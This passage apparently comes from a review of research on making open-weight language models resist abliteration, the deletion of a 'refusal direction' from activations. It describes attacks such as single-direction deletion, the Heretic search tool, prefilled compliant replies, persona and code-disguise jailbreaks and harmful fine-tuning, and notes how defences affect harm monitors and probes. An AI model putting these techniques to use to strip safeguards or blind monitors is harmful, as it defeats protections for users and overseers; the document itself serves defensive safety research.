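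The researchers then attacked each model by deleting one direction, chosen to remove the most refusals while keeping at least 70% of the answers coherent. The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions before and after the deletion, and how fine-tuning alone changed the MMLU score.

| Model | Original refusals | Extended refusals | MMLU change from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | −1.3 points |
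| Qwen2.5 3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | −0.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | −1.1 |

In two of the defended models, deletion produced less compliance than in the originals and also did more damage to capability. It lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points in the 1.5B and 7B versions with extended refusals, compared with about 1 point in the originals.

The experiment shows that deleting one direction had less effect, but it does not show that refusal occupies more dimensions. The attack computes its direction from activations on the prompt, while the explicit refusal now comes a paragraph into the reply, so the direction may miss the signal that leads to refusal even if that signal is still one-dimensional. The judge also classified answers as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that gave the harmless overview and never declined could count as refusing.

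It is unclear how well a probe would work on these models. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations, which doesn't by itself determine how well a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts. Deleting the refusal direction shrank this distance much less in the defended models than in the undefended ones, but the fine-tuning had already shrunk it by 21% in the 3B model and 33% in the 7B model. The study also did not measure over-refusal, which is an important gap because the method trains a model on thousands of refusals.

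### Varied openings and stable rank

Labunets offers an explanation of why formulaic refusals might be easy to delete, and tests it on OLMo-2 1B. His argument starts with the first token of the refusal. During training, the loss on that token is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability the model gives to the correct token r. The gradient of this loss with respect to the final activation is:

gradient = (average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities) − (output vector of r)

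Training moves the activation towards the output vector of r, the first token of the refusal. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful example pulls the activation towards the same vector. The changes then concentrate in very few directions, and deleting just one of them can remove much of what the training added.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a set of vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix M, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it is:

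stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The numerator is the total squared length of the vectors, and the denominator is the largest part of that total that a single direction can capture. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and k if they divide equally among k perpendicular directions. For example, with two directions, it is 1 when every harmful prompt scores 6 on both, and 2 when half the prompts score 6 only on the first and the other half score 6 only on the second.

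The first tokens of the refusals can be represented as a matrix with one row per training example, which has a 1 in the column for that example's first token and 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of this matrix is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 1.25 if 80% do, and 16 if they divide equally among sixteen tokens. The stable rank of the gradients is usually lower, because they also depend on the model's predictions and on how similar the tokens' output vectors are.

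#### The experiments

Labunets first checked whether refusal in the finished model looks like the product of such training. He measured how one small training step towards a refusal changed the activations. On average, the change pointed along the refusal direction, while training steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved the activations the opposite way. These changes had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, and so did the differences between harmful prompts' activations and the harmless average, although each set contained 60 prompts. The match was only partial in the middle layers, where deletion works best.

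He then paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals that used between one and sixteen different openings, without changing the model. More openings raised the gradients' stable rank in the last layer and also in the middle layers, where it was about twice as high.

In another test, he compared sets of 80 prompts that differed in how varied the openings of their refusals were. Activations from the more varied sets had a higher stable rank, and deletion removed slightly fewer refusals. But the sets contained different prompts, so their subject matter could also have affected the result.

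The best evidence comes from fine-tuning. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and stopped each run when the refusal rate first reached 60%. He then deleted the difference-in-means direction. Models trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals. He also tested the 8-opening and 16-opening runs throughout training. Deleting the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen, a difference of only seven refusals on 40 questions.

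Some of his other results show that stable rank is not the whole explanation. In both of those runs, deletion worked best when refusal first reached its highest rate and worked less well after further training, even though the openings stayed the same. In the released versions of OLMo-2 1B, deletion removed far fewer refusals after the first stage of chat training than after later stages, although the stable ranks were about the same.

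The explanation fits the results for extended refusals, whose openings vary naturally because they start with an overview of the topic. But Labunets tested only one small model and deleted only one direction. Spreading refusal over several directions may do little against an attacker who deletes several. He also did not measure over-refusal, general ability or probe accuracy in the fine-tuned models, and he thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

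### Hiding the refusal direction

Another approach is to make the refusal direction hard to compute. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a method, AMRA, that edits the weights so that random substitutes replace the activations that normally produce refusal. It then corrects the weights that take these activations as input, so that the model behaves as before. After an attack, Llama 3 8B's refusal score was only 2.16 points higher with AMRA than without it. Gemma 2 9B's score was 14.7 points higher, but the model lost more usefulness.

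INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means. At each step, it selects the prompts that are easiest to separate, recomputes the direction r and reduces:

separability along r = (difference between the class means)² / (sum of the class variances)

This is half the square of d′. Other terms in the loss train the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts, and to refuse even when an attacker has written a compliant opening to its reply.

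INSEP thus weakens one of the properties that a monitor needs, and a monitor that uses the difference in means would work badly on the defended model. The model still has to distinguish harmful requests in order to refuse them, so a newly trained probe might work if that information lies along other directions. The information could also be in a form that no linear probe can read. Brugere and colleagues do not include probe accuracy in the benchmark scores they give each defence.

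#### A comparison of defences

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, including Heretic, a tool that searches automatically for an effective edit. The overall score multiplies three numbers: one minus the average harm, the worst of three measures of answer quality (including over-refusal), and the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

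| Defence | Harm after simple deletion | Harm after Heretic | Coherence | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

ART resisted simple deletion well but did much worse against the automated search. AMRA had very low harm scores partly because its answers were often incoherent. ReFAT barely helped against deletion, and its model was more vulnerable than the undefended one when the attacker wrote the start of the reply. ReFAT scored lower than no defence on five of the eight models, and each of the other published defences did so on at least one.

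Over-refusal can also make a defence look better than it is. On Llama 3.2 1B, a method that disturbs the model's activations during training reduced harm to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless test requests. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP raised over-refusal only from about 5% to 6% and left MMLU unchanged.

INSEP had the best average overall score on all eight models, with no clear trend by model size, but the comparison favours it. It was the only method trained against prewritten openings, one of the five attacks tested, and the attackers' prompts largely overlapped with its training data. The other defences ran with their published default settings. Tuning raised some of their scores by up to 0.32, although the best of the other defences still reached only 0.76 on Qwen2.5 7B. Brugere and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks or an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended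 model.

### Linking refusal to the recognition of harm

HARC, a method that researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities published in July 2026, uses a model's recognition of harm to strengthen refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) first measured how different jailbreaks affected the signals along the harmfulness and refusal directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a jailbreak that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Repeatedly rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both.

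However, the harmfulness signal became strong for the first two jailbreaks and moderate for the third as the model wrote its harmful answers. A monitor that reads the reply could therefore catch some attacks that one that reads the prompt would miss.

HARC trains the model so that both signals are active on harmful prompts and neither is active on harmless ones. It measures each signal as the cosine similarity between an activation and the matching direction, at the last token of the request for harmfulness and the last closing token for refusal:

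loss on harmful prompts = max(0, 0.5 − harmfulness) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal)

loss on harmless prompts = max(0, harmfulness) + max(0, refusal)

A harmful prompt with a harmfulness signal of 0.4 and a refusal signal of 0.1 has a loss of 0.5, made up of 0.1 for harmfulness and 0.4 for refusal, so training acts mostly on the refusal signal. No term in the loss links the two signals directly. They become linked because training raises both on the same prompts.

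HARC applies the same loss to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. It also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. It acts on up to four layers where harmfulness and refusal are most distinct, and recomputes the directions every 200 steps.

#### Results at two sizes

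Chua and colleagues tested HARC against four kinds of jailbreak prompt. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, as scored by a language model. XSTest and CoCoNot measure how often the model refuses requests it should answer, and capability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Model | Harm score | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot | Capability |
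|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 66.8 → 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 71.4 → 71.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 79.3 → 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 79.8 → 78.5 |

HARC greatly reduced harm at both model sizes, though the reduction was larger in the bigger Llama model and smaller in the bigger Qwen model. Over-refusal rose on both tests in both larger models, and on CoCoNot it rose more than fivefold in Qwen2.5 72B. Chua and colleagues' claim that the method does not increase over-refusal therefore holds only for the smaller models.

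Ordinary refusal training accounts for part of the benefit. On three of the jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B had an average harm score of 0.49 originally, 0.23 after training with only the refusal examples and the term that preserves harmless answers, and 0.12 with the full method. The losses on the two signals therefore cut the remaining harm score by about half.

The code jailbreak was the hardest to stop, with a harm score of 0.24 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 in Qwen2.5 72B after training. The models hardly represent these prompts as harmful, so HARC has little signal to strengthen. Larger models should recognise disguised requests better, but that improvement is slow.

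#### HARC and open weights

HARC should keep harm readable because it strengthens the harmfulness signal on harmful prompts and suppresses it on harmless ones. After training, the representations of persona and rewording jailbreak prompts moved towards those of ordinary harmful prompts, while those of harmless prompts stayed separate. But the harmfulness and refusal directions also became more similar in the trained layers, so it may be harder to tell from a monitor whether the model has detected harm or is about to refuse.

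The same change could make deleting the refusal direction more damaging. If the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the deletion would remove 49% of the signal along the harmfulness direction instead of 1%. Chua and colleagues designed HARC for attackers who can only write prompts and did not test it against deletion.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC against fine-tuning, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to return Llama 3.1 8B to its original vulnerability. Ordinary refusal training failed about as quickly, while a defence that changes the representations of harmful prompts more broadly remained partly effective until about 400 examples. They think HARC's narrow focus helps preserve the model's other abilities but also makes the defence easier to undo. They recommend HARC for models that users can reach only through a hosted service.
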